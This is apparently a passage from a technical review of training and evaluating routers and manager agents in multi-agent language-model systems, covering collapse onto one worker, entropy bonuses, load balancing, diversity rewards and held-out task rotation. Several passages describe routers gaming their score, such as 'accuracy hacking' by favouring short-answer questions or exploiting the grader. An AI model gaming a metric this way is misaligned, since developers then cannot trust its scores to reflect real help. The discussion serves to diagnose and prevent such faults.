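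The usual way of scoring routers encourages the first of these. Suppose a model of ability θ solves a question of difficulty d with probability σ(θ − d), where σ is the logistic function. A strong model with θ = 2 then leads a weak one with θ = 0 by 46 percentage points at d = 1, but by only 4 at d = 5, where both usually fail. A router that maximises correct answers per dollar should therefore save the strong model for moderately hard questions.

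Whether that is a fault depends on what users want. Wang and colleagues argue that people would prefer a capable model to attempt the hardest questions even if it will probably fail. They acknowledge that this is a judgment, and a developer who counts only correct answers can reject it.

A router can similarly gain by picking questions with short answers, because these cost the least to send to the strong model. Starting from a very weak model, the researchers sent the fifth of questions with the shortest answers to the strong model and reached 59.5% accuracy. That was 1.6 points less than they got from sending the hardest fifth, at 1.5% of the price. They call this "accuracy hacking" and propose charging each model's average cost per answer, which would remove the advantage of picking short ones. The strategy resembles exploiting a proxy if the score is meant to measure help on hard problems,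 but it is a legitimate way to save money if developers value every question equally.

Some routers match models to sources by a written rule rather than a learned one. OpenRouter chooses among the models that its users have recently called most for each type of task. The vLLM router sends each category of question to the model with the best record in that category. It came close to random choice, partly because the researchers had supplied those records from their own training questions.

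Choosing a wide variety of models does not prevent poor results. Orca, which learns from feedback, spread its choices over 96 models with no detectable preference by source, yet it had the worst result. It may still have been exploring, since it had 1,000 questions to learn from before the test, or about five for each of the 187 available models.

#### The choice of models

Wang and colleagues conclude that the set of available models matters more than the router. Gemini 3.7 Flash trailed Opus 5 by only 1.6 points and cost 96% less. Even a router given the true difficulty of every question gained at most one point from having more than two models. Their own router avoided all four faults but was no more accurate than choosing randomly between the same two models.

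This conclusion covers routers that send harder questions to stronger models. A larger set of models could help more if they had different specialities. The researchers found only weak signs of that among current models, but on SPROUT, an older collection of results, routing by source beat routing by difficulty. They tested single questions, mostly with one attempt per model, so the result does not extend to orchestrators that respond to intermediate work.

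### Company accounts

Developers of deployed systems can see faults that outsiders cannot, but they publish few figures. Anthropic's June 2025 post *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* describes the manager behind its research feature. Early versions sometimes created 50 workers for a simple question, and vague instructions led workers to repeat one another's searches. This looks like spurious parallelism, but Anthropic mentions no reward for creating workers and treated the problem as a fault of prompting. Its engineers added rules to the manager's prompt about how many workers to create for a given task and told the manager to describe each subtask more precisely.

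OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. Many users complained about weak answers. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote the next day that the router had broken for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem much less capable. Users would have seen the same weak answers if the router had learned to favour the fast model, but OpenAI blamed an outage, so the episode is no evidence of collapse through training. OpenAI also said it was adjusting how the router decides, so the outage may not have been the only problem.

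OpenAI has said that it trains this router on signals that include which answers users prefer and when they switch models manually. Both are imperfect proxies for a good choice of model, since a user may prefer a fluent wrong answer. OpenAI's statements do not establish whether the router has exploited the gap between these signals and a good choice.

### Behaviour and cause

Auditors can establish that a manager underuses a worker and, if they run that worker on the same tasks, measure how much this hurts performance. They can also find the cause of a particular answer by shuffling a verifier's candidates, replacing one worker's message, or forcing a different delegation, then checking whether the answer changes.

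The cause of a learned habit is hard to find because it lies in the training run. Suppose an audited manager sends 95% of its calls to the coder. It may have started with a strong preference for the coder, been penalized too heavily for calling the other workers, or trained beside a coder that improved with practice. All three histories can produce the same manager, so tests of that manager alone can't distinguish them. Saved copies from earlier in training would show when the preference appeared. To show why it appeared, developers would have to repeat the training with one part changed, several times if chance could affect the outcome. Outside auditors rarely have the code, data or money for that.

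## Experiments on entropy bonuses, load balancing and diversity objectives

Developers have three standard ways to keep a manager from collapsing. An entropy bonus rewards the manager for spreading probability across the workers in each choice, a load-balancing term pushes the workers towards equal average use, and a diversity objective rewards workers for differing from one another. Researchers have tested these remedies mainly on game-playing agents, single language models, and gates inside one neural network. In none of those tests did they train a manager of separate language-model workers, so the results are better evidence of how each remedy works and fails than of how much it would help such a manager. The closest case is BaRP, the router that always chose the least accurate of six models on household tasks despite its entropy bonus. An entropy bonus therefore doesn't always prevent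 collapse, though this result doesn't show how much effect the bonus had.

### Entropy bonuses and the length of options

Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* that an entropy bonus also keeps options from getting shorter. Their method trains a manager and its options together on billions of game steps. When the manager picks an option, it also picks how many steps the option will run, which can be 2, 4, 8 or a higher power of two.

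Suppose the best plan is to fight for eight steps. The manager can call the fighting option once for eight steps, twice for four, or four times for two. Because all three earn the same reward, the bonus pushes the manager towards choosing each length equally often, which keeps it from choosing mostly the shortest one. Option-critic needed a deliberation cost to achieve something similar.

Henaff and colleagues did not see options shrink, but the ablations they list (runs with one part of the method changed) don't include a run without the bonus, so other parts of the design could explain the result. The shortest available length is two steps, so options cannot shrink to one step. The manager also fixes the length in advance, whereas option-critic's options began to shrink because it compares continuing with choosing again after every step.

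The argument also depends on how the bonus enters training. Henaff and colleagues add it to the loss at each decision. If developers added it to the reward instead, a manager could receive four bonuses for four short calls but only one for a single long call, so the reward would favor short options.

### Entropy loss in language models

Reinforcement learning often makes a language model's choice of words much more predictable, which is known as entropy collapse. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces it mainly to tokens with a positive advantage, which come from attempts that did better than expected. Training makes these tokens more probable, which concentrates the distribution. The paper also finds that how fast entropy falls depends on the diversity of the training data, how far the training method limits each update, and how often it reuses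 old attempts.

*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) notes that entropy bonuses bring little gain in language-model training, and attributes this to the huge number of possible responses, very few of which are good. Under a bonus of strength τ, the optimal policy picks each token w with probability proportional to exp(r(w)/τ), where r(w) is the token's reward. Suppose one of 100,000 tokens earns a reward of 1, the others earn nothing, and τ is 0.1. The good token has a weight of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, but the others have a combined weight of almost 100,000, so even the optimal policy picks the good token only about 18% of the time.

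When the manager chooses among three workers instead of 100,000 tokens, the same calculation gives the good worker 99.99% of the calls. A bonus on the choice of worker could therefore work even if a bonus on the manager's words does not. The disappointing results from language models may not apply to managers, but this calculation is not evidence that the bonus works for them.

Researchers have tried to make the entropy bonus more selective. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* proposes computing entropy over a smaller set of tokens and adjusting the bonus's weight during training, and reports consistent improvements over its baselines. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) masks the bonus so that it applies to only some choices. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, explains that a uniform bonus is inefficient because entropy is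 higher where a model plans or changes direction than where it carries out a step. In a language-model manager, the name of the next worker is one of the few positions where exploration matters for preventing collapse.

The weight of an entropy bonus remains hard to set because a bonus that is too small fails to prevent collapse, and one that is too large makes the output too random. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes successive versions of a search agent in which entropy first collapsed and then exploded. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that sampling at a higher temperature delays entropy collapse but does not prevent it.

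### Varied reasoning that ignores the input

A bonus can also keep entropy high while the behaviour becomes useless. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained language models as single agents on tasks such as Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and FrozenLake, which involves crossing slippery ice. The agent writes out its reasoning before acting each turn. During training, the reasoning for any one situation stayed varied but depended less and less on the situation, which they call template collapse. The work also appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Understanding Reasoning Collapse in Multi-Turn Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

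With X for everything the agent has read and Z for its reasoning, the total variety of the reasoning splits into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X).

The entropy of the reasoning, H(Z), is the sum of the mutual information between input and reasoning, I(X;Z), and the variety of the reasoning for a given input, H(Z|X). Developers usually monitor H(Z|X), which can stay high while the mutual information falls to zero.

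The mutual information between inputs and reasoning can't be computed directly because reasoning texts are too varied, so Wang, Gui and colleagues used a matching test. They calculated the probability the model assigned to each piece of reasoning given each input in the batch. If the reasoning depends on the input, it should usually be most probable given its own input. With 64 inputs, reasoning that doesn't depend on them would match only 1.56% of the time. In training, the match rate fell well before the success rate did, while entropy did not signal the coming drop in success.

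Across runs with different training settings, the best version of the mutual information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with the success rate, while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. Mutual information is therefore the better warning sign, although it still leaves most of the differences between runs unexplained.

According to Wang, Gui and colleagues, the collapse occurs because the reward has little influence on the policy when all attempts at a task earn similar rewards, while the entropy bonus and the penalty for moving away from a reference model influence it as strongly as before. In measurements on six groups of tasks, the influence of the reward grew with the spread of the rewards, but the influence of the bonus and the penalty hardly changed. On tasks that the agent always solves or always fails, training therefore mostly adds variety unrelated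 to the input.

The same thing can happen to a manager's choice of worker. Suppose half of the tasks are search questions and half are programming problems, and the right worker's success rate is 0.2 higher than the other's. The closed form for the bonus gives these optimal policies:

| τ | Calls to the right worker | Entropy of overall use | Mutual information | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
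| 0 | 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.1 | 88% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.024 |
| 0.2 | 73% | 1 bit | 0.16 bits | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 62% | 1 bit | 0.04 bits | 0.076 |

A strong bonus removed nearly all of the manager's specialisation without changing how evenly it used its workers, so a developer who watched only this measure would not notice the loss.

The proposed remedy skips the uninformative tasks. Before each update, the method ranks tasks by the spread of their rewards and keeps only the top ones that together make up a set share of the total spread. With the basic setup, a 3-billion-parameter model trained by PPO, this raised the best success rate on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9% and the average over four tasks by 6.9 points. The average improved for every algorithm and model tested, though some individual scores fell by up to 3 points.

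The size of the Sokoban gain is uncertain. In another experiment with the same model and game, the improvement ranged from 3.2 to 8.6 points, depending on how the researchers divided 128 attempts among tasks. The evidence for the mechanism is stronger. In four separate training runs, each on a different quarter of the tasks ranked by reward spread, both success and mutual information fell steadily from the top quarter to the bottom. On FrozenLake, the method's advantage disappeared once the ice moved the agent at random most of the time, because the reward spread then reflected luck. This limit matters for managers with unreliable workers.

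### Load balancing in mixture-of-experts networks

Most experience with load balancing comes from mixture-of-experts networks. Each mixture-of-experts layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a gate that scores them for each token. Only the experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the gate. This lets developers enlarge a model without using all of it for every token.

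Experts and gate learn together, so the practice loop applies here too. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, observed this and added a penalty. The importance of an expert is the sum of its gate weights over a batch, and the penalty is

importance loss = w × (standard deviation of importance / mean importance)².

If three experts have 60%, 30% and 10% of the total weight, the squared term is 0.38. It is 0 when all shares are equal and 2 when one expert has all the weight. Equal importance does not ensure equal work, since one expert can receive a few tokens with large weights and another many tokens with small ones. The paper therefore added a second, similar loss on the number of tokens each expert receives.

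In its test with 256 experts, the busiest expert had almost 18 times the average load without these losses, and at most 1.5 times with them. Adding the losses also reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 39.8 to about 35.6. Perplexity was nearly the same for every combination of loss weights tried, although the weights varied by a factor of 100.

Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, sent each token to a single expert and used a simpler loss:

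balancing loss = α × N × Σ fᵢ × Pᵢ.

The load-balancing loss in Switch Transformers is αN Σ fᵢPᵢ, where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the gate gives it. Only Pᵢ is differentiable, so the loss pushes each expert's probability down in proportion to fᵢ, most strongly for the busiest expert. Before scaling by α, the loss is 1 when all experts are used equally, and 1.48 when one of two experts gets 90% of the tokens and an average probability of 80%. Switch Transformers tested values of α from 0.1 to 0.00001 and chose 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without interfering with the main training goal.

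A balancing loss can still conflict with that goal, because its gradient changes the gate for reasons unrelated to the quality of the output. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) describes a way to avoid most of this conflict. The system gives each expert a bias and adds it to the expert's score only when selecting experts. After each training step, it lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises the bias of underloaded ones by a small fixed amount. The weights on the experts' outputs still come from the original scores.

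Suppose one expert scores 0.60 on a kind of token and another scores 0.55. If the first is overloaded and the second is underloaded, the method lowers the first expert's bias and raises the second's by 0.001 per step, so their adjusted scores are equal after 25 steps. DeepSeek compared this method with a balancing loss on two smaller models, and the bias method did better on most benchmarks. DeepSeek still kept a very weak balancing loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

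Balancing can also undermine the specialisation it is meant to protect. *Raw-Routed Mixture of Adapters* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites Guo and colleagues, who argue that the balancing loss makes experts overlap. This is plausible, because when the loss sends similar tokens to different experts, those experts learn from similar material.

### Equal use of unequal workers

Using experts equally makes sense in a mixture-of-experts network for reasons that often don't apply to a manager's workers. The experts start out interchangeable, are the same size, and need the same amount of compute. They also often run on different chips, so an overloaded expert delays the others. Because the experts learn, one that receives unfamiliar tokens can become good at them, but a search agent with frozen weights can't become good at programming by being sent programming problems.

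Suppose 80% of a manager's tasks are search questions and 20% are programming problems, and each of two workers solves only its own kind. If the manager sends every task to the right worker, all of them get solved. If it must use both workers equally, it has to send 30% of all tasks to the wrong worker, so the success rate drops to 70%.

A soft penalty may do no harm. If the manager moves a fraction x of all tasks from the searcher to the coder, its objective under the importance loss is

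1 − x − w × (0.6 − 2x)².

Moving tasks raises this total only if w is above about 0.42. If w is 1, the manager maximizes the total by misdirecting 17.5% of the tasks. The threshold is lower when the workers are closer in ability. If the right worker is only five percentage points better, the manager starts misdirecting tasks at a weight of 0.021. A weight that is harmless when the workers differ greatly can therefore reduce accuracy when they are more similar, although each mistake then reduces it by less.

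Equal use is harder to justify when workers differ in price. On Abstract2Title, the oracle router sent over 99% of prompts to one cheap model, so perfectly balanced routing would mean paying for other models on most prompts without gaining accuracy. Balancing over small batches creates a similar problem even when the workers are equally useful overall. If a batch contains only search questions, the penalty is lowest when half of them go to the coder.

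Temporary balancing is easier to justify while the workers are still learning. In the earlier practice example, equal use would let worker B overtake A within about 140 tasks. Developers could then remove the penalty, much as Kimi K2.5's developers phased out their bonuses, and the manager would have a reason to send more tasks to B. Developers could also set unequal target shares based on each worker's results and price, but they would need test results from every worker to do so.

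### Routing on the raw input

Load balancing cannot help a router that lacks the information it needs to choose between experts. Phan and colleagues studied this problem in models that forecast time series such as electricity demand. In these models, a large pretrained network processes the recent data, and several small experts turn its output into forecasts. Many such networks first normalise each stretch of data by subtracting its mean and dividing by its spread. This makes a calm week and a volatile one look more alike, so a router that receives the normalised data may be unable to match each week to the right expert.

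When part of the pretrained network was trained along with the experts, the gate's entropy fell to zero in seven of 12 settings and stayed below 0.55 in the rest, where the maximum possible was 1.61. In one comparison, the collapse took about 40 training steps. Without the normalisation, entropy recovered to between 0.66 and 1.32 in the same network.

Phan and colleagues attribute the collapse to the missing information. But the normalisation also removes that information when the whole pretrained network is frozen, and they report that the collapse starts only once part of the network can learn. Feedback must therefore contribute too. The favoured expert's updates adapt the shared network to that expert, which makes the gate more likely to choose it. The collapse seems to require both a gate that cannot distinguish the inputs and a shared representation that adapts to the favoured expert.

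Their remedy addresses both. The gate reads the raw data, which training cannot change, and the pretrained network stays frozen. On the three datasets with detailed results, this reduced the forecasting error by 44% to 49% compared with the best single expert. The gate on raw data also beat single experts in all 54 comparisons, including many in which part of the shared network could still adapt. In 720 runs, load balancing and the other standard remedies closed only 10.9% of the gap that the new input closed. Restoring only the missing mean and spread did not work either, and 11 of 18 settings collapsed again.

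A language-model manager needs input that shows how requests differ. Suppose another model condenses every request to one sentence before the research assistant's manager sees it, and the summary leaves out an attached spreadsheet. The manager can't tell that the request needs the coder. As long as the summaries hide such differences, an entropy bonus or a balancing term would only make the manager guess more often. Giving the manager the original request could make specialisation worthwhile.

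### Rewards for being different

Diversity objectives act on the workers instead of the manager. The best known is DIAYN, from *Diversity Is All You Need* by Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018). It trains a set of skills, which are low-level policies, without any task reward. With S for the state, A for the action and Z for the skill, it maximises

I(S;Z) + H(A|S) − I(A;Z|S).

The first term is large when the states an agent visits reveal which skill it is using. The second favours varied actions. The third discourages skills that differ only in the actions they choose and not in the states they reach. To estimate the first term, DIAYN trains a discriminator, a classifier that guesses the skill from the state, and rewards the skill with

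r = log q(z|s) − log p(z),

where q(z|s) is the discriminator's probability for the right skill and p(z) is how often that skill runs. With four equally common skills, a state that the discriminator attributes to the right skill with 80% confidence earns 1.16 in natural logarithms. A state that tells it nothing earns zero.

Henaff and colleagues tested a variant with a manager that learned from the task reward. One option also earned the task reward, while each of the others earned the probability that the discriminator assigned to it. They used two small games, one in which the agent must retreat to heal between fights and another in which it must collect gold and still reach the stairs in time. The system learned more slowly than one with hand-written option rewards but reached a similar final score, and it clearly beat an agent without options.

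This is useful evidence because a hierarchical system trained on the task reward alone did not match the hand-written rewards in either game. Having several options was apparently not enough, and giving them different rewards helped. But both games need two clearly different behaviours that take the agent to different places, and a discriminator rewards that kind of difference. Henaff and colleagues do not report the same test on NetHack, the much larger game in their main experiments.

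A more direct approach rewards options for choosing different actions. Deshpande, Harshavardhan and Ravindran (2018), in *Discovering Hierarchies Using Imitation Learning from Hierarchy Aware Policies*, used it in grid worlds, where a program learned options by imitating recorded behaviour and often learned nearly identical ones. They minimised

−(log-likelihood of the recorded actions) − λ × Σ KL(πᵢ, πⱼ),

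where the sum covers all pairs of different options. KL divergence measures how much the action probabilities of two options differ, so a larger λ pushes them further apart.

| λ | Error | Median option length (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.368 | 1.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.378 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 4.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.37 | 2.85 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 1.0 |

Options lasted longest at an intermediate λ. Deshpande and colleagues suggest that with a very large λ, the options became so useless that the manager chose single actions instead. Their results do not show that the term weighted by λ improved the system, since the error was highest where options were longest and returned to about its original level once options became short again. The results table includes no measure of how different the options became or of the spread across runs.

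A large weight can do damage because KL divergence has no upper limit. If one option chooses between two actions equally often, a second option can keep raising the divergence by choosing one of them less and less often. A probability of one in 1,000 gives a divergence of about 2.8, and one in a million gives 6.2. The diversity term can reward this even if the rare action is the right one. In a state where only one action is correct, the term is zero if every option chooses that action and higher if any option makes an error.

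### Differences that do not help

Workers can also differ in ways that have no effect on the task. In DIAYN, two skills are easy to tell apart if they make the agent stand still in different corners of a room. Language models can differ in many more such ways. A coder that comments its programs in French is easy to distinguish from one that comments in English, but the two may fail on the same problems.

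Role prompts can also make agents seem more diverse than they are. *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (2026) gave three copies of one language model the roles of a methodical solver, a skeptical verifier and a concise expert, then converted their reasoning on 100 mathematics questions into vectors. The average cosine similarity between the agents' vectors was 0.888, where 1 means the same direction. By another measure, the three agents provided about as much variety as 2.17 completely distinct ones. The paper concludes that the roles changed the phrasing more than the reasoning.

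That conclusion needs some caution because texts about the same question share a topic, which makes their vectors similar even when the arguments differ. The result also depends on the program that produces the vectors, and a second program gave a similarity of 0.908. Comparing which questions each agent gets wrong would be a better test of whether the agents complement one another.

The committee's vote gave more weight to agents with more distinctive reasoning. To increase diversity, the researchers transformed the vectors representing that reasoning until they were completely dissimilar, then recalculated the weights. Accuracy was 83%, compared with 87% for the original vectors. A second run gave 84% and 85%, so the difference is within chance. The transformation made diversity perfect by the geometric measure, but the agents' written reasoning was unchanged and the committee was no more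 accurate. Workers could raise a reward based on such a measure without becoming more useful.

### A broken collapse without a gain

A remedy can spread out a router's choices and still make the system worse. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues, 2026) reports this result for a router inside one frozen language model. For each question, the router picks a program that specifies which of the model's layers to skip, run once or run twice. The default is to run every layer once, in order. This router chooses between computations rather than agents, but the problem is of the same kind.

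The trained router chose the default every time, although there seemed to be much to gain from other choices. On the easiest of five levels of mathematics, the default answered 48.2% of the test questions correctly with the model Qwen3-8B, while a search that could check each answer found a working program for 88.5%.

Westerhoff and colleagues tried several ways to break the collapse. Three of them moved a large share of the 500 test questions away from the default:

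| Change to the router | Questions moved | Newly correct | Newly wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 0 | 48.2% |
| Lower threshold for dividing the layers into segments | 32.4% | 10 | 13 | 47.6% |
| Penalty on keeping layers unchanged | 36.2% | 6 | 43 | 40.8% |
| More weight on rare operations | 62.2% | 4 | 102 | 28.6% |

The last change made the router's choices the most varied, so it would rank as the most successful by usage statistics, but it lost 25 correct answers for each one it gained.

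The router chooses an operation for each part of a program separately, which helps to explain the collapse. The default program made up only 4.4% of its training examples, but about 84% of the labels for individual operations were "run once", so picking the most common operation for each part produces the default. A manager that decides separately whether to call each worker could make the same mistake. If every task needs exactly one of three workers, and each is needed equally often, "don't call" is right two-thirds of the time for each worker, so a manager that picks the more common answer each time would call nobody.

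The remedies failed because the router proposed useful programs but had not learned which one suited which question. Its five highest-ranked programs included a working one for 60.5% of the questions, compared with 54.0% for five random samples from the unchanged model. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that the router may have been unable to rank programs because its training data contained only ones that had worked, so it never learned from failures.

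They also reran the router from the earlier study they were trying to reproduce. It usually did not collapse in that setup, and it improved accuracy with some models. The gain came from repairing the format of the answers, and a single fixed program applied to every question was even more accurate. So varied choices and higher accuracy together were not enough to show that the router had learned to choose.

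### Masking the loss on a decision

Developers can also protect a decision by leaving it out of training for a while. AdaCoT, a method by Lou and colleagues (2025), does this for a language model that decides whether to reason at length before it answers. The model first learns from labelled examples which questions need long reasoning. In later reinforcement learning, this decision can collapse, so that the model always reasons at length or never does. AdaCoT therefore removes the token that carries the decision from the loss:

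loss = −Σ mₜ × A × log π(token t | earlier tokens).

Here A is the advantage of the whole response, and the mask mₜ is 0 for the decision token and 1 for all others. The reward still trains what the model writes after the decision, but no longer directly changes how often it chooses each option.

The same method could protect a manager that shares a model with its workers. Suppose developers train the research assistant only on programming problems for a while. Nearly every successful attempt calls the coder, so ordinary training would make the model more likely to call the coder for all kinds of questions. If the developers masked the tokens that name the worker, the model could improve at programming without being rewarded for choosing the coder.

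Masking only preserves what the manager already does. If the manager learned from the labelled examples to overuse the coder, it will keep doing so, because the reward can no longer correct it. The masked decision can also still change, because training on the rest of the text updates the parameters they share. Developers would therefore still have to measure the manager's choices on mixed tasks during training, and remove the mask when they want the manager to learn to delegate better.

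## Evaluation and training on rotated held-out tasks

A manager can score well on its training tasks even if it has collapsed to calling a single worker or learned to exploit its reward. If the coder can solve every training task, a manager that always calls the coder gets full marks, and its score doesn't show what it would do with a question that needs the searcher. If the manager has learned to exploit the program or model that grades its answers, the exploit raises its score. Testing on new tasks can reveal that the manager doesn't call the searcher when it should. It reveals the exploit only if the exploit fails on the new tasks or a different grader scores them.

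In held-out task rotation, developers keep some families of tasks out of training, test the manager on them, then repeat with other families. The phrase does not appear to be an established name, but the method is close to cross-validation, in which researchers divide their data into parts and test on each part after training on the rest. Ordinary cross-validation divides the data at random, so each part contains roughly the same mix of families and a collapsed manager scores about the same on each. Rotation avoids this by holding out whole families.

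Researchers who train game-playing agents have a similar problem, because an agent can do well by memorising levels. OpenAI's Procgen benchmark, released in 2019, has 16 games with program-generated levels, so researchers can train an agent on a fixed set of levels and test it on new ones. Agents trained on few levels did much worse on new ones, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to do equally well on both. However, a new level of the same game resembles a new task from the same family, so this kind of test would not show whether a manager trained on programming can delegate a search.

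### Rotation in testing and in training

Developers use rotation as a test by training a separate manager in each round, each from the same starting copy. The results show how well the training method prepares a manager for unfamiliar tasks, but the test does not improve any of the managers.

To use rotation in training, developers keep training one manager across rounds while changing the mix of tasks. This affects what the manager learns but spoils the later tests, because the manager has already trained in the first round on the task family held out in the second.

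Long rounds can also do harm. In the extreme case where the manager can't distinguish the families, its choice drifts towards whichever worker suits the current round. With the earlier learning rate of 0.1 and a reward difference of 0.2, about 2,700 updates on programming tasks take the coder's share from 50% to 99%. The manager then needs another 2,700 updates on search tasks to return to an even split. Rounds of 40 updates would move the share by only about 10 percentage points. But very short rounds are almost the same as training on a mixture of all the families, so rotation may add little to a good mixture.

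New tasks also do not show how workers compare if the manager keeps calling the same one. Li and colleagues trained routers on records from three routing policies: a small language model, Claude, and Claude with retrieved examples. On a combined measure of accuracy and speed, no router did better than the policy that produced its training data.

### A protocol with six task families

Suppose the developers of the research assistant have six families of tasks. They hold out two in each of three rounds:

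| Round | Training | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Programming, data analysis, document search, fact-checking | Formal proofs, legal research |
| 2 | Document search, fact-checking, formal proofs, legal research | Programming, data analysis |
| 3 | Programming, data analysis, formal proofs, legal research | Document search, fact-checking |

They also set aside a final set of tasks from other families, which they do not use for any decision. The protocol then has five steps:

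1. Fix the training settings, the graders and the weight on cost.
2. In each round, train a new manager from the same starting copy, preferably several times with different random seeds.
3. Test each manager on new tasks from all six families, and run every worker on the same tasks.
4. Report success, worker shares, mutual information and the gap to the oracle for each family.
5. Choose a design, train it on all six families, and test it once on the final set.

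Mutual information normally describes all the families together, but developers can split it into one part per family. For family t, the part is

D(t) = Σ p(w|t) log₂ [ p(w|t) / p(w) ],

where p(w|t) is worker w's share of the calls within the family and p(w) is its share overall. The average of D(t) over the families, weighted by how common they are, is the mutual information between family and worker.

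The next table shows invented results for the first round, with a searcher and a coder as the only workers and equally common families.

| Family | In training | Success | Coder's share | D(t), bits | Gap to oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Yes | 81% | 95% | 0.38 | 5 points |
| Data analysis | Yes | 77% | 90% | 0.24 | 6 points |
| Document search | Yes | 79% | 10% | 0.96 | 5 points |
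| Fact-checking | Yes | 74% | 15% | 0.77 | 7 points |
| Formal proofs | No | 42% | 90% | 0.24 | 6 points |
| Legal research | No | 38% | 90% | 0.24 | 41 points |

The manager does badly on both held-out families, but for different reasons. Formal proofs are hard for both workers, and even an oracle router would solve only 48% of them. On legal research the oracle would reach 79%, and the manager falls 41 points short of that because it sends most questions to the coder. The share of tasks sent to the coder and D(t) are the same in both families, so only the gap between the manager and the oracle reveals the routing fault.

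Developers cannot compute an exact oracle for an orchestrator because there are too many possible plans. They could instead compare the orchestrator with a rule that always calls its most-used worker, and repeat some runs with a different first delegation.

### How many tasks a test needs

Suppose one manager solves 50% of tasks and another solves 55%. If the two attempt different tasks, developers need about 1,570 tasks for each manager to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The standard error of the difference is then about 1.8 points, so the true difference of 5 points is about 2.8 standard errors. An observed difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens 80% of the time when the true difference is 0.84 standard errors above that threshold.

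Fewer tasks are enough if both managers attempt the same ones, because tasks that both solve or both fail add no noise to the comparison. If one manager alone succeeds on 10% of the tasks and the other alone on 5%, about 470 tasks give the same chance of detecting the difference.

These figures apply to new tasks from the same families. For a claim about new families, the number of families matters more, and six is very few. If one manager beats the other in all six, a sign test gives a p-value of 0.03, but if it wins in only five, the p-value rises to 0.22.

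### A collapsed router on medical questions

When Garg and Sagtani tested their Alpaca-trained router on medical questions from MedQA, its accuracy fell from 78.7% to 39.2%. "Accuracy" here appears to mean label accuracy, the share of questions for which the router picked the cheapest adequate model. Because the router had already collapsed to picking the smallest model on Alpaca, the drop may reflect that this model was adequate for fewer MedQA questions, rather than a failure to generalize to an unfamiliar domain.

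The score of a rule that always picks the smallest model can be calculated from their other results. On each set of questions, it equals the share that the smallest model answers fully correctly, divided by the share that at least one model answers fully correctly.

| Questions | Always the smallest model | Trained router |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 79.3% | – |
| MBPP (programming) | 78.5% | – |
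| Alpaca (instructions) | 76.7% | 78.7% |
| ShareGPT (conversation) | 64.9% | – |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.3% | 54.1% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 39.3% | 39.2% |

The router's scores are within two points of the rule's wherever both are available, so it probably kept choosing the smallest model and scored lower because that model is adequate for fewer medical questions. Users could get many more wrong answers as a result. Among answers with a readable choice, the smallest model was correct on 42.9% of the MedQA questions and the largest on 83.3%.

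The table also shows why holding out one task family is not enough. If the researchers had held out only programming, the collapsed router would have appeared to transfer perfectly.

Some tests of newer systems still use a single fixed split. Lin and colleagues trained their manager on simulated household tasks, questions that require several documents, and mathematics. They tested it on four other task sets, including science experiments in a text-based simulator and graduate-level science questions. *ADIAS* (2026) optimised the program around an agent using one family of household tasks, in which the agent cleans an object and puts it away. The optimised system solved 94.0% of 134 tasks from several families, compared with 78.4% for the best competing system. The benchmark, ALFWorld, has six families, and repeating the optimisation with each of the other five would show how much the result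 depends on the family chosen.

### New workers

Developers can also rotate the pool of workers to test whether a manager has learned what each worker can do or has only learned to prefer certain names. Swapping two workers' descriptions is an easier way to run the same check.

*Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) replaced the whole pool of workers with four unfamiliar ones without retraining the managers. The average score of one manager, Conductor, fell from 44.0 to 40.9, almost the same as the best single agent's 40.8. But Conductor scored below that agent on six of the eight benchmarks. The paper's own system, which separates planning from the choice of worker, fell only from 51.5 to 50.2. This smaller drop supports separating the two, although the systems may differ in other ways.

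Showing that a manager calls a new worker is much weaker evidence than showing that the worker helps. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) added a debate between agents, which the manager had not seen before, to the manager's choices on programming problems. Debate received 14.8% of the selection probability, compared with the 14.3% it would have received if the manager had chosen at random among the seven methods. The paper treats the 14.8% as a sign that the manager can use methods it has not seen. The manager may have chosen debate for the right problems, but an average over all problems can't show this.

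*AgentConductor* (2026) gave a manager trained only on programming two new workers, an online searcher and a visual checker. The manager included both in its plans without further training, and the system solved 15.8% of 50 general-assistant tasks. (That is 7.9 tasks, so the figure may be an average over several runs.) Running the same tasks without the two workers would show how much they contributed.

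### New prices

A good router should change its choices when prices change. In *MeterRouter*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a manager that receives each model's price as an input and builds a small team for each question. In one experiment, they trained it on the same questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, at three different prices for the model gpt-oss-120b.

| Price of gpt-oss-120b | First worker uses it | Accuracy | Cost per question |
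|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of normal | 92.1% | 75.0% | \$0.00009 |
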